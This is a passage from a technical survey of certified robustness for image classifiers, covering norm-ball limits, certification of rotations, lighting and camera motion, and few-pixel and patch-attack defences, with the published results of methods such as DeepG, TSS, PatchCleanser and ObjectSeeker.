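A stronger claim is that training a network against small changes also protects it against other kinds of change. Mangal and colleagues cite studies that found this. Kang, Sun and colleagues tested the claim in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), using six attacks not used in training: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, artificial fog, artificial snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise.

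They used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and attacked each network at six strengths. A score of 100 means a network did as well as the best networks trained against that attack. Training sizes in the table are on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
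| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Norm-ball training at size 4 tripled the average score and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points. Between sizes 4 and 16, the L-infinity score kept rising while the average for the other attacks fell. A developer who looked only at L-infinity results would have picked a network that was worse on average against the other attacks.

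L2 training transferred better, even to attacks as different as warping and snow, although it didn't help substantially against fog. Training against both norms at once took twice the computation and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. Much of the gap remained, since networks trained against one specific attack scored above 80 on it.

Some of the benefit doesn't require adversarial examples. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its ordinary accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%.

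Kang and colleagues used adversarial training, so networks trained for certification may behave differently. Their fog and snow are also attacks, with the position or strength of the effect chosen to cause errors, so we can learn little from them about ordinary weather. The traffic-sign results of Franco and colleagues are more relevant to accidental changes. Training against small pixel changes didn't make their network reliable when signs appeared at unusual angles or sizes, and the network misclassified most of the rescaled signs.

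### Too strict for accidents

When nobody is attacking, critics can instead complain that a norm ball demands too much. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident mistakes, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones.

A norm-ball certificate has to rule out errors even from perturbations optimised to cause them. Certified training loses ordinary accuracy to achieve this, which isn't worthwhile if the only threat is noise that will practically never land on the worst point in the ball. A probabilistic guarantee suits that threat better.

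Accidental errors aren't always random, though, since a miscalibrated sensor can add the same error to every picture. If that error is harmful, it will be harmful every time, and a calculation that assumes independent noise in each picture won't account for it. A certificate for a ball that contains the error would still hold.

### Is the research still worthwhile?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, but they still defend studying it. Like Mangal and colleagues, they see it as necessary but not sufficient for security, and its exact rules let researchers compare methods and measure progress. They recommend similarly precise problems for language models, where a norm ball has no obvious counterpart because a harmful answer is unacceptable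 whatever the input. They also ask researchers to state whether a paper aims to fix a real vulnerability or improve scientific understanding.

The value can be much lower for someone protecting a network. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors are expensive and bring little benefit. Cullen and colleagues want certification research to continue, but to start from real applications, cover more kinds of change and compare costs. These positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because a problem can be useful for science even if it models a particular attacker poorly.

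### Questions for a given application

A developer can judge how well a norm ball fits an application by asking what causes the input to change and what limits those changes. The table compares a spam filter with a camera whose only problem is sensor noise.

| Question | Camera with sensor noise | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an original input? | Yes, the picture that a noiseless camera would take | Usually not; the spammer writes the message from scratch |
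| What limits the change? | The sensor's physics, which the developer can measure | The message must still deliver its advertisement |
| How often will changes leave the ball? | Rarely, at a rate that the developer can calculate | Whenever a larger change works better |
| Will anything search for the worst point? | No | Yes, if spammers can try many versions |
| Are there easier ways to cause a failure? | Glare and dirt, which need separate tests | New wording, text inside images, compromised accounts |
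| What do extra ordinary errors cost? | Depends on what the camera controls | Lost mail, often worse than a spam message getting through |

A norm ball suits the earlier camera example, where the noise is half a brightness level and fewer than one picture in 100,000 falls outside an L-infinity radius of 3/255. A certificate for the whole ball is harder to obtain than a noise guarantee, but it is worth the extra effort if the camera may also have small systematic errors, or if the network can be certified with little loss of accuracy.

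For the spam filter, a ball makes sense only if it describes an edit that spammers make. Gilmer and colleagues exempt one earlier spam study from their criticism because it gave a realistic reason for limiting how many features an attacker changes. They also praise a filter designed to withstand deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time, although neither defence stops a spammer who writes a new message.

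The filter may also be only one part of the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam protection as four layers, which check for automation, illegitimate account access, abnormal behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one blocked them. A certificate for the content classifier covers part of the last layer, so before certifying the classifier, the developer should find out how much of the spam that gets through is slightly altered copies of messages it already catches.

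## Certifying rotations, lighting changes and other semantic perturbations

A semantic perturbation, such as a small rotation, a shift or a change in lighting, alters an image but not what it shows. Most of these perturbations produce images far outside the usual norm balls.

If the left half of an image is black (0) and the right half is white (1), moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a whole column of pixels from white to black. In a 224 by 224 colour image, that changes 672 numbers by 1, which is a change with an L2 norm of √672 ≈ 25.9. Rotating the image about its centre moves the edge most at the top and bottom. The rotation figures below leave out the corners.

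| Image | Change | L-infinity size | L2 size | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | Shift by one pixel | 1 | 5.3 | L-infinity 0.1 and 0.3, L2 1.58 |
| 28 by 28, grey | Rotation by 5° | 1 | 3.5 | Same |
| 224 by 224, colour | Shift by one pixel | 1 | 25.9 | L2 0.5 to 3 |
| 224 by 224, colour | Rotation by 1° | 1 | about 23 | Same |

Enlarging the ball doesn't help, because an L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

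### A ball of angles instead of pixels

The alternative is to limit the parameters of the transformation. A rotation certificate then states that

for every angle θ from −5° to 5°, F(x rotated by θ) = F(x).

For rotation, the perturbation set is a curve through the space of images, with one image for each angle. Testing the network every tenth of a degree doesn't prove how it behaves at the angles in between. By contrast, a developer can test every whole-pixel shift, because there are finitely many.

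### DeepG: bounding every pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) extended deterministic verification to such sets with a tool called DeepG. DeepG handles rotation as follows.

1. Split the range of angles into short pieces.
2. Calculate each pixel of the rotated image at a few sample angles. The program traces the pixel back to its position in the original image and takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels there, which is called bilinear interpolation.
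3. Fit one straight line below the sampled values and another above them.
4. Calculate how far the true value could cross each line between samples, using a limit on how fast it can change, and shift the line by that amount.
5. Pass the lines to an ordinary verifier, which bounds the margin for every image between them. The certificate is valid only if every piece passes.

In the paper's example, the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45°). Across five sample angles, the value of one pixel in a handwritten digit falls from 0.98 to 0.44, and the best line below these samples is 1.07 − 0.90φ. The true curve can dip below that line by at most 0.10, so DeepG lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which stays at or below the curve at every angle in the range.

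Earlier work gave each pixel a fixed interval instead of sloping lines. Like the camera-movement box described above, these intervals allow combinations of pixel values that never occur. The lines exclude many of these combinations because they tie all the pixels to the same φ. For digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, the interval method certified no images and DeepG certified 77%.

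These percentages are shares of the images that the network classifies correctly, so they aren't certified accuracies. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10°, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images. The network's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%, so its certified accuracy was 62.5%. Combined changes were harder to certify. The share was 34% when digits could rotate by 5°, change by 5% in size and contrast, and change slightly in brightness.

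Training affected the results as much as the bounds did. For the two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12% of digits with ordinary training, 46.5% when training included shifted images, and 77% when it also included adversarial pixel changes. Training on adversarial pixel changes helps because the region between the linear bounds contains images that no shift can produce, and the verifier has to rule out errors on those too.

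### TSS: voting over transformed copies

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing so that, for some transformations, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the input instead of copies with pixel noise.

Certifying a semantic perturbation with randomized smoothing is easy when two transformations in a row equal a single one of the same kind. Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 to every pixel and the classifier then adds a random amount b. The total change is 0.1 + b, so the attacker has only shifted the distribution of b, and the smoothing theorem applies to brightness as it does to pixels. If b is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the top class gets 90% of the votes, the certificate covers any brightness change below 0.2 × 1.28 ≈ 0.26.

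Gaussian blur also composes exactly. Blurring with a radius of 3 and then 4 is the same as blurring once with a radius of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. The noise has only one or two dimensions, so the certificate doesn't weaken as the number of pixels grows. A brightness change of 0.4 has an L2 norm of about 155 on an ImageNet image, and TSS certified 70% of test images against it.

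Rotation doesn't compose exactly. Rotating an image by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°, because each rotation involves interpolation, which blurs the image a little. A vote over random rotations of an already rotated image is therefore not a shifted version of the original vote, so the theorem doesn't apply.

For rotation, TSS covers the curve of rotated images with norm balls. It rotates the image to many sample angles and uses Gaussian pixel noise to certify an L2 radius at each. It then calculates the interpolation error M, the greatest L2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sample. If M is smaller than every certified radius and all the samples get the original answer, the whole range is certified.

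M is hard to bound because it covers infinitely many angles. TSS measures distances at a second, finer set of angles and adds a margin based on how fast the distance can change between them. This step doesn't require running the network. In one CIFAR-10 setting, TSS used 556 sample angles with 200 finer ones per interval, so it needed 556 votes instead of more than 100,000. The method still needs a lot of computation for images with sharp edges. For the half-black colour image above, an L2 ball of radius 0.5 covers only about 0.017° in each direction, so covering 30° each way would take roughly 1,750 balls.

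The table shows results on 500 ImageNet images. The last two columns give accuracy when an attack searches for the most damaging parameters. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly.

| Change | Certified accuracy of TSS | TSS under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, 40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
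| Shift by up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation by up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation by up to 30° and brightness, 20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

For brightness and contrast, TSS gave both a proof and a far more robust classifier. For rotation, it gave a proof but almost no extra robustness under attack, and for scaling, the ordinary network did 13 points better. This is probably because rotation and scaling certificates need a base classifier that tolerates heavy pixel noise, which lowers accuracy.

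On CIFAR-10, TSS reached a certified accuracy of 70.6% for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 62.5% for DeepG. For rotations of up to 30°, TSS reached 63.6% and DeepG 10.6%. However, DeepG could combine rotation, scaling and shearing. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) points out that smoothing methods like TSS couldn't handle several geometric transformations at once.

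### Faster bounds

Recent deterministic work keeps DeepG's basic approach. PWL, from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), replaces each straight line with several connected segments that follow the pixel's curve more closely.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Super-DeepG, a faster version of DeepG that replaces step-by-step optimization with formulas a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For digits rotated by up to 30°, both tools reached a certified accuracy of 98%, but Super-DeepG cut the time per image from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10°, both reached 65%, and the time fell from 40 minutes to about two seconds.

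The extra speed lets a developer use shorter pieces. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits with pieces of 6°, fewer than PWL's 91%, but 98% with pieces of 1°. It also certified 18% of TinyImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 5°, on a network without geometric training. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report that neither DeepG nor PWL scales to that dataset.

A faster tool, FGV, uses plain intervals and relies on extremely short pieces. It matched Super-DeepG on networks trained specifically for FGV. On a CIFAR-10 network without that training, FGV's certified accuracy stopped improving at 23%, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

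### Moving the camera

Rotating a picture in its plane corresponds to tilting the camera sideways (roll). Turning the camera left or right (yaw), turning it up or down (pitch) or moving it through space changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the DeepG approach to these movements for flat objects such as traffic signs and runways.

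A homography is the formula that maps one view of a flat surface to another. It divides each point's coordinates by a quantity that depends on depth, which makes distant parts look smaller. Given the camera's position and angle, the formula gives each pixel's source in the original picture, and the bounding then proceeds much as in DeepG. If the camera only turns about a fixed centre, the formula is exact even for scenes that aren't flat.

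Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the share of images certified for camera rotations of up to 5° about one axis.

| Movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |

For the digits, the certified share under yaw fell from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. Another classifier, which detects runway visibility for pilots, had no robustness training. It had certificates for 16% of images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres and for 1% when the camera could turn by 1°.

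Durand and colleagues describe these results as vulnerabilities, but some of the counterexamples may be false alarms, because the set between the pixel bounds also contains images no camera position produces. On the traffic signs, 178 checks timed out.

Earlier work used smoothing to certify robustness to camera motion in scenes with depth, but Durand and colleagues note that this approach needs a point cloud, a set of measured three-dimensional positions in the scene. Their method avoids the need for one by assuming that the scene is flat, that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves and that the lens distortion is known.

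### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Nobody has a simple formula for fog or for the way evening light falls on a street. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generative model on pairs of images, each consisting of an original x and an altered version of it. The trained generator g takes x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is

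S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

A norm ball can also be defined around a generator's input code z instead of around an image. A developer can treat the generator and classifier as one function of z and apply randomized smoothing to z. The certificate is then valid for every image that the generator produces from codes in the ball, but it doesn't establish that those images include the changes that occur in practice.

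Wong and Kolter propose testing this on pairs the generator hasn't seen. For each real altered image, they search the set for the closest generated one and record the distance, called the approximation error. They trained one generator on 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion of CIFAR-10 images, and its average error was 0.005.

If the 0.005 is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, the paper's example measure, the typical error is √0.005 ≈ 0.07 per colour value, or about 18 brightness levels. The L2 distance between the real image and its closest match is then about 3.9, well beyond the usual certified radii for CIFAR-10, so a certificate for the generated image may not cover the real one.

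The chosen ε also excludes some real changes. Wong and Kolter used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the altered images, so even the largest ball excludes a quarter of them.

The learned sets were useful for training. At radius 3.9, accuracy under attack was 66.1% for a network trained against the learned set and 17.8% for an ordinary one. The lighting experiment used a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Under the strongest attack, a network that labels materials was 35.4% accurate when trained on the learned set and 27.1% accurate when trained directly on the photographs. All of these accuracies were measured against particular attacks and are not certified.

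The later methods ApproxLine and GCERT also certify changes in a generative model's code space, such as changes to faces or weather. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) object in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that such methods need a lot of training data for each new kind of change. Their own method avoids this by describing the change in words.

The method applies to models that convert images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and give an image the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image's. The embeddings of two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane and leaves the rest unchanged. Each label's score is then a simple function of the angle, so a formula gives the angle at which the prediction changes.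 In the gyoza example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

The calculation is exact for a path of embeddings, but a photograph of a more triangular gyoza may not have an embedding on that path. The calculation also gives no guarantee against pixel changes that move the embedding off the path.

### Can anyone specify "looks the same"?

Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify semantic similarity between arbitrary images in a way that supports certification. Someone could train a second model to predict whether two images show the same thing, but the definition of similarity would then depend on that model's opaque workings. An attacker might fool both models at once, so a certificate that relied on the second model would be unsound.

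This is an argument, not a theorem, but Tramèr and colleagues give it some support by proving that finding a distance that always groups images by class is as hard as classifying them.

Parameterised sets don't refute the argument, because each specifies only one narrow kind of similarity. "Rotated by at most 5°" has an exact definition, but a person still has to decide that such a rotation preserves the label. Larger rotations can change the label, as when a rotation of 180° turns a 6 into a 9.

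Learned sets come closer to what Mangal and colleagues warn about, since a second model determines what counts as a variation. But once training ends, the generator is a fixed function and S(x) is a precisely defined set. An attacker can't make a valid proof about that set false, though they can submit an image outside it. The generator could also produce an image whose true class differs from that of x. The risk therefore lies in the choice of set rather than in the proof, and a developer can at least measure it on new examples.

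The word-based method is more vulnerable to errors in the model's embeddings. The same model defines what "triangular" means and classifies the result, so an error can affect both.

### What a semantic certificate leaves out

A certificate for one transformation doesn't cover others, even those that change the image much less. A rotation certificate covers only exact rotations of the image, so adding noise of even one brightness level to a rotated image usually takes it outside the certified set. A developer who needs protection against both rotation and noise has to certify them together.

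Certifying two changes separately doesn't certify them together either. For the linear classifier from the earlier sections at (1, 1), lowering x₁ by 0.5 is safe, and so is lowering x₂ by 0.4, but doing both reduces the margin from 2 to −1.1 and changes the answer. The computation needed to certify combinations grows quickly. If the range of each of a camera's six movements has to be split into ten pieces, certifying all six together takes a million pieces. Durand and colleagues tested one movement at a time.

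The proof also concerns images that a program renders, which can differ in several ways from the camera images that the deployed system receives.

- A rotated picture has empty corners. TSS blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, but a real camera records more of the scene there. Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images for yaw up to 2.5° when they filled the gaps with black and 42% when they mirrored the picture's edge.
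- Interpolation blurs a rotated picture, whereas a turned camera takes a new, sharp one.
- The brightness formula in TSS has no upper limit, but a camera records everything above its maximum as white. Darkening such a picture doesn't bring back the lost detail.

A developer can measure this gap by photographing an object at known angles and comparing the photographs with rendered versions. The certificate must then also cover a norm ball around every rendered image, wide enough to contain the difference. Li, Rimanic and colleagues added an L2 radius of 0.05 to rotation and brightness changes on ImageNet, and certified accuracy fell from 26.8% to 26.6%. But that radius allows an average difference of 0.03 brightness levels per colour value, far less than the noise of the example camera in the section on choosing a radius.

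## Certifying against patches and changes to a few pixels

A rotation or a change in lighting alters almost every pixel of an image. A sticker on a road sign leaves most pixels unchanged but can change the rest completely. Like a rotation, it usually takes the image far outside the commonly used norm balls.

### Few-pixel sets and patch sets

Two other perturbation sets limit where the changes are instead of how large they are.

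- The L0 set of radius k contains every image with at most k changed pixels, whatever their positions and new values.
- The patch set contains every image that differs from the original only inside one connected region of a fixed size and shape, usually a square. The region can be anywhere and can have any content.

An L0 certificate suits a camera with a few faulty pixels, since a dead pixel can be wrong by any amount. It also has a counterpart for text, where an attacker replaces a limited number of words. In a colour image, a radius of 3 could mean three pixels or three individual colour values, so the certificate has to give the unit. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts pixels, but the attack program it used to find counterexamples counts individual colour values.

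A patch attack is a special case of an L0 attack, as Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. But the changed pixels must be adjacent, which greatly reduces the number of places to check.

| Change | Image | Possible locations |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 pixels | 28 by 28 | 80,007,984 |
| Any 5 pixels | 28 by 28 | about 2.4 × 10^12 |
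| Any 25 pixels | 28 by 28 | about 10^47 |
| One 5 by 5 patch | 28 by 28 | 576 |
| One 32 by 32 patch | 224 by 224 | 37,249 |

A computer can check 37,249 patch positions one at a time, but the patch's content is harder to handle because the attacker can freely set all 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour patch. The main patch defences avoid analysing that content by running the network on copies of the image in which the patch is partly or wholly hidden. L0 verifiers analyse the network itself and must handle a huge number of pixel combinations.

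### Verifying every choice of pixels

The obvious method for certifying against changes to any k pixels is to run an ordinary verifier once for each choice of k pixels, letting those pixels take any value and fixing the rest. For three pixels in a handwritten digit, this takes 80 million runs. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen reduced the number in 2023 with a verifier called Calzone, which checks larger groups of pixels.

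Calzone relies on covering designs, which are collections of pixel groups such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one group. For example, pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, and the three groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all of them. A group of 50 pixels contains 19,600 sets of three, so covering every set of three in an image of a digit takes at least 4,083 such groups. Actual designs need more because the groups overlap.

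1. For each group, Calzone runs a box verifier in which every pixel of the group can take any value.
2. If the proof succeeds, it covers every choice of k pixels inside the group.
3. If the proof fails, Calzone covers the group with smaller groups and tries again.
4. When a group has only k pixels left, an exact solver settles the question.

Large groups mean fewer runs, but each proof is harder because a box with 50 free pixels includes images in which all 50 have changed, although the attacker can change only three. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes a later version, CoVerD, which mixes groups of different sizes and estimates in advance which design will take the least time.

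Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks*, improved the proof inside each group. To find a lower bound on a linear function when at most k inputs can change, they compute how much each input could lower it and subtract only the k largest amounts. Their example is the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which equals 3.95 at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65), with each input limited to between −1 and 1. The three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55, so a box, which lets all three change, gives a lower bound of −12. If only two can change, the bound is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. In the small network that contains this function, the same rule raises the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, which is enough to prove the property.

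The rule made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems, but it is too weak to replace the covering designs. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied it to whole CIFAR-10 images, allowing one pixel to change, it certified none of the 61 images that Calzone had proved robust.

FocusBranch, a verifier by Deng and colleagues, relaxes the requirement that one group contain all the changed pixels. For instance, it can consider every change to four pixels in which at most two of them lie outside a given group. If it can't prove robustness for such a case, it either splits the group or fixes the position of one more changed pixel. It first samples cases of each kind to predict which plan will be fastest.

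Deng and colleagues tested 11 small networks, each on 100 images of digits or clothing, with five changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image. They left out images for which they already knew an adversarial example, which left 740 of the 1,100 combinations of network and image. FocusBranch verified 641 of these (58% of all 1,100), CoVerD with the improved bounds verified 375, and the original CoVerD verified 100. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 367 of 646 cases. For CIFAR-10, they tested only ten images with three changed pixels, and FocusBranch verified four.

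While these verifiers certify an ordinary network, an earlier approach by Levine and Feizi certifies a vote. The base classifier receives only a few randomly chosen pixels, such as 45 of a digit's 784, and the system takes the most common answer over many selections. If an attacker changes five pixels, about 26% of the selections include at least one of them, so a class with more than 76% of the votes keeps its majority. The system has to estimate the votes from samples, as in Gaussian smoothing, because there are about 4 × 10^73 possible selections.

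This vote works poorly against patches. A 5 by 5 patch changes 25 pixels, and about 78% of the selections would include at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote would not give a certificate.

### A vote that a patch can only partly reach

Levine and Feizi solved this by choosing adjacent pixels. For a 32 by 32 image, the base classifier receives a vertical band 4 columns wide, with the rest of the image blank. The band can start at any of the 32 columns and wraps around at the edge. This gives 32 votes, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

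Suppose a patch is 5 columns wide. A band overlaps the patch if it starts at one of those 5 columns or one of the 3 to their left, so the patch affects at most 8 bands. The other 24 are the same with and without the patch. In the worst case, all 8 affected votes move from the leading class to the runner-up. Each move reduces the lead by 2, so the patch can reduce it by at most 16.

| Votes without the patch | Lead | Worst case with the patch | Result |
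|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 6 | 20 | 18 to 14 | Certified |
| 23 to 9 | 14 | 15 to 17 | Not certified |

A lead of exactly 16 could become a tie. The system breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the certificate then holds only if the leading class has the lower number. The image with 23 votes to 9 may still be robust, because the attacker may be unable to change all 8 votes.

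The system counts all 32 votes instead of sampling them, so this certificate has no probability of error. The certificate also doesn't depend on the patch's height, so it covers a strip 5 columns wide that runs the full height of the image. But it doesn't cover every patch with a smaller area. A patch 10 columns wide and 2 rows high has 20 pixels, but it overlaps 13 bands and could reduce the lead by 26, which is enough to overturn a vote of 26 to 6.

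With 5 by 5 pixel patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's defence reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% and classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly. An earlier defence based on interval bounds reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, with 42 by 42 pixel patches, Levine and Feizi's figures were only 13.9% and 44.6%. A network given one narrow band of an image at a time lacks much of the information needed to tell a thousand classes apart.

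### Hiding the patch twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides a small part of the image and runs the network on the rest. This works with any image classifier, and a good one can usually recognise an object when a small part is missing.

The defender first estimates the largest patch to expect and builds a set of masks. For a 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. Each mask is shifted 33 pixels from the next in each direction (slightly less at the edges), so at least one mask completely covers the patch in each of its 37,249 possible positions.

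That mask hides the whole patch from the network. But the defender doesn't know which mask does this, and the attacker may control the network's predictions under the others. PatchCleanser therefore masks the image in two rounds.

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Leave it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the results. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
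3. If no mask passes step 2, return the most common answer from step 1.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns the correct label if the network classifies the unaltered image correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks.

For the proof, let H be a mask that hides the whole patch. Once H is applied, the attacked image and the original are identical, so the network gives the correct answer whenever H is one of the masks.

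- If the procedure stops at step 1, all the answers agree, and one of them is the correct answer under H. The returned label is therefore correct.
- If it stops at step 2, H was one of the second masks, so one of the 36 matching answers is correct, and so is the returned label.
- Suppose it reaches step 3 and the most common answer is wrong. The answer under H is correct, so it differs from the most common one, and step 2 must have tested H. All 36 answers with H in place are correct and therefore agree, so the procedure would have stopped at step 2. This is a contradiction, so the most common answer must be correct.

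To certify a test image, the developer checks all 666 pairs of masks on the unaltered image. The developer doesn't have to construct a patch, because the proof holds whatever the patch contains. As with smoothing, the certificate applies to the whole procedure, not to the network alone.

When the network is in use, the same theorem applies to a received image, with the network's prediction in place of the true label. If all 666 predictions agree, the procedure would have given the original image the same label. An image with an effective patch will usually fail this check, since most masks leave the patch visible. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification for images that already contain a patch.

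On ImageNet, a vision transformer protected in this way classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, up from 26.0% for the best earlier defence. On CIFAR-10, with patches of the size Levine and Feizi tested, certified accuracy was 89.1%.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. The last two rows of the table come from a sample of 500 images.

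| Attacker's patch on ImageNet | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 64 by 64 pixels (8%) | 46.1% |
| One square, 112 by 112 pixels (25%) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% (68.2% for a square on the same images) |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% (63.2% for one square of 2% on the same images) |

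Xiang and colleagues found six shapes that together can cover any rectangle of that area, from a thin line across the whole image to a square. For two patches, the defence has to use pairs of masks instead of single masks, so the developer has to check the network under combinations of four masks.

The procedure with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image. With fewer, larger masks, it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

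### Patch results from 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but how many images it can certify depends on how well the classifier handles masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, with two ordinary networks for German traffic signs, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

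The study also tested the networks against actual patches. Without training on masked images, adding PatchCleanser lowered accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other. With that training, the defended networks reached 80.9% and 85.7%. The patches targeted the undefended networks, so a patch designed against the defence could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified figure on the test images.

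In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one, so the number of network runs grows with the number of masks instead of its square. The masks overlap so that k of them hide any given patch. When the network's answers disagree across masks, the system returns a class that appears exactly k times, on the reasoning that the k masks hiding the patch produced it. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's.

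An assessor should examine that rule. Suppose k is 2 and an attacker's patch makes the network output "yield" under two of the masks that don't cover the patch, while the network still outputs the correct answer, "stop", under all the other masks. The rule then selects "yield" because it appears exactly twice. PatchCleanser needs its second round because an attacker may be able to influence the outputs this way. The higher figure is therefore comparable only if CertMask's proof rules out such cases.

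Other systems offer a weaker guarantee called certified detection, under which a patch may prevent an answer but can't cause a wrong one without an alert. As with other systems that can abstain, an attacker can force an alert every time. Xiang and colleagues tested an earlier system of this kind, Minority Reports, which certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. When they adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's accuracy on unaltered images, both systems certified about 60%.

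*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) attacked several detection systems with real adversarial patches. The systems withstood a larger share of attacks than the certified share, and the gap was wider on traffic signs than on ImageNet.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a patch can make it miss one. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies against these hiding attacks. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, masks everything on one side of each line, and runs an ordinary detector on each masked image. Some masks remove the whole patch, so the detector can still find the object if enough of it is visible. A further step removes duplicate boxes without losing the guarantee. The same masks work for patches of many sizes and shapes, so the defender doesn't need to estimate the patch size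 as precisely as with PatchCleanser.

The certificate applies to particular objects in an image and covers only attacks that hide them, so a patch may still make the detector report an object that isn't there.

Recent tests give conflicting results on how well ObjectSeeker handles several patches. In *DisPatch* (2025), ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly because it assumes a single patch and most of the test images contained more. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences against one, two and three patches and found that ObjectSeeker lost less than most. That comparison restricted the attacks to fit the assumptions of certified defences, which may explain the difference. It also found that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

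In the same comparison, PAD and NutNet, two defences without certificates, outperformed the certified ones. Both kept their average precision, a standard score for detectors, above 80%. These results cover only the attacks in the test.

### How well the patch set matches a real sticker

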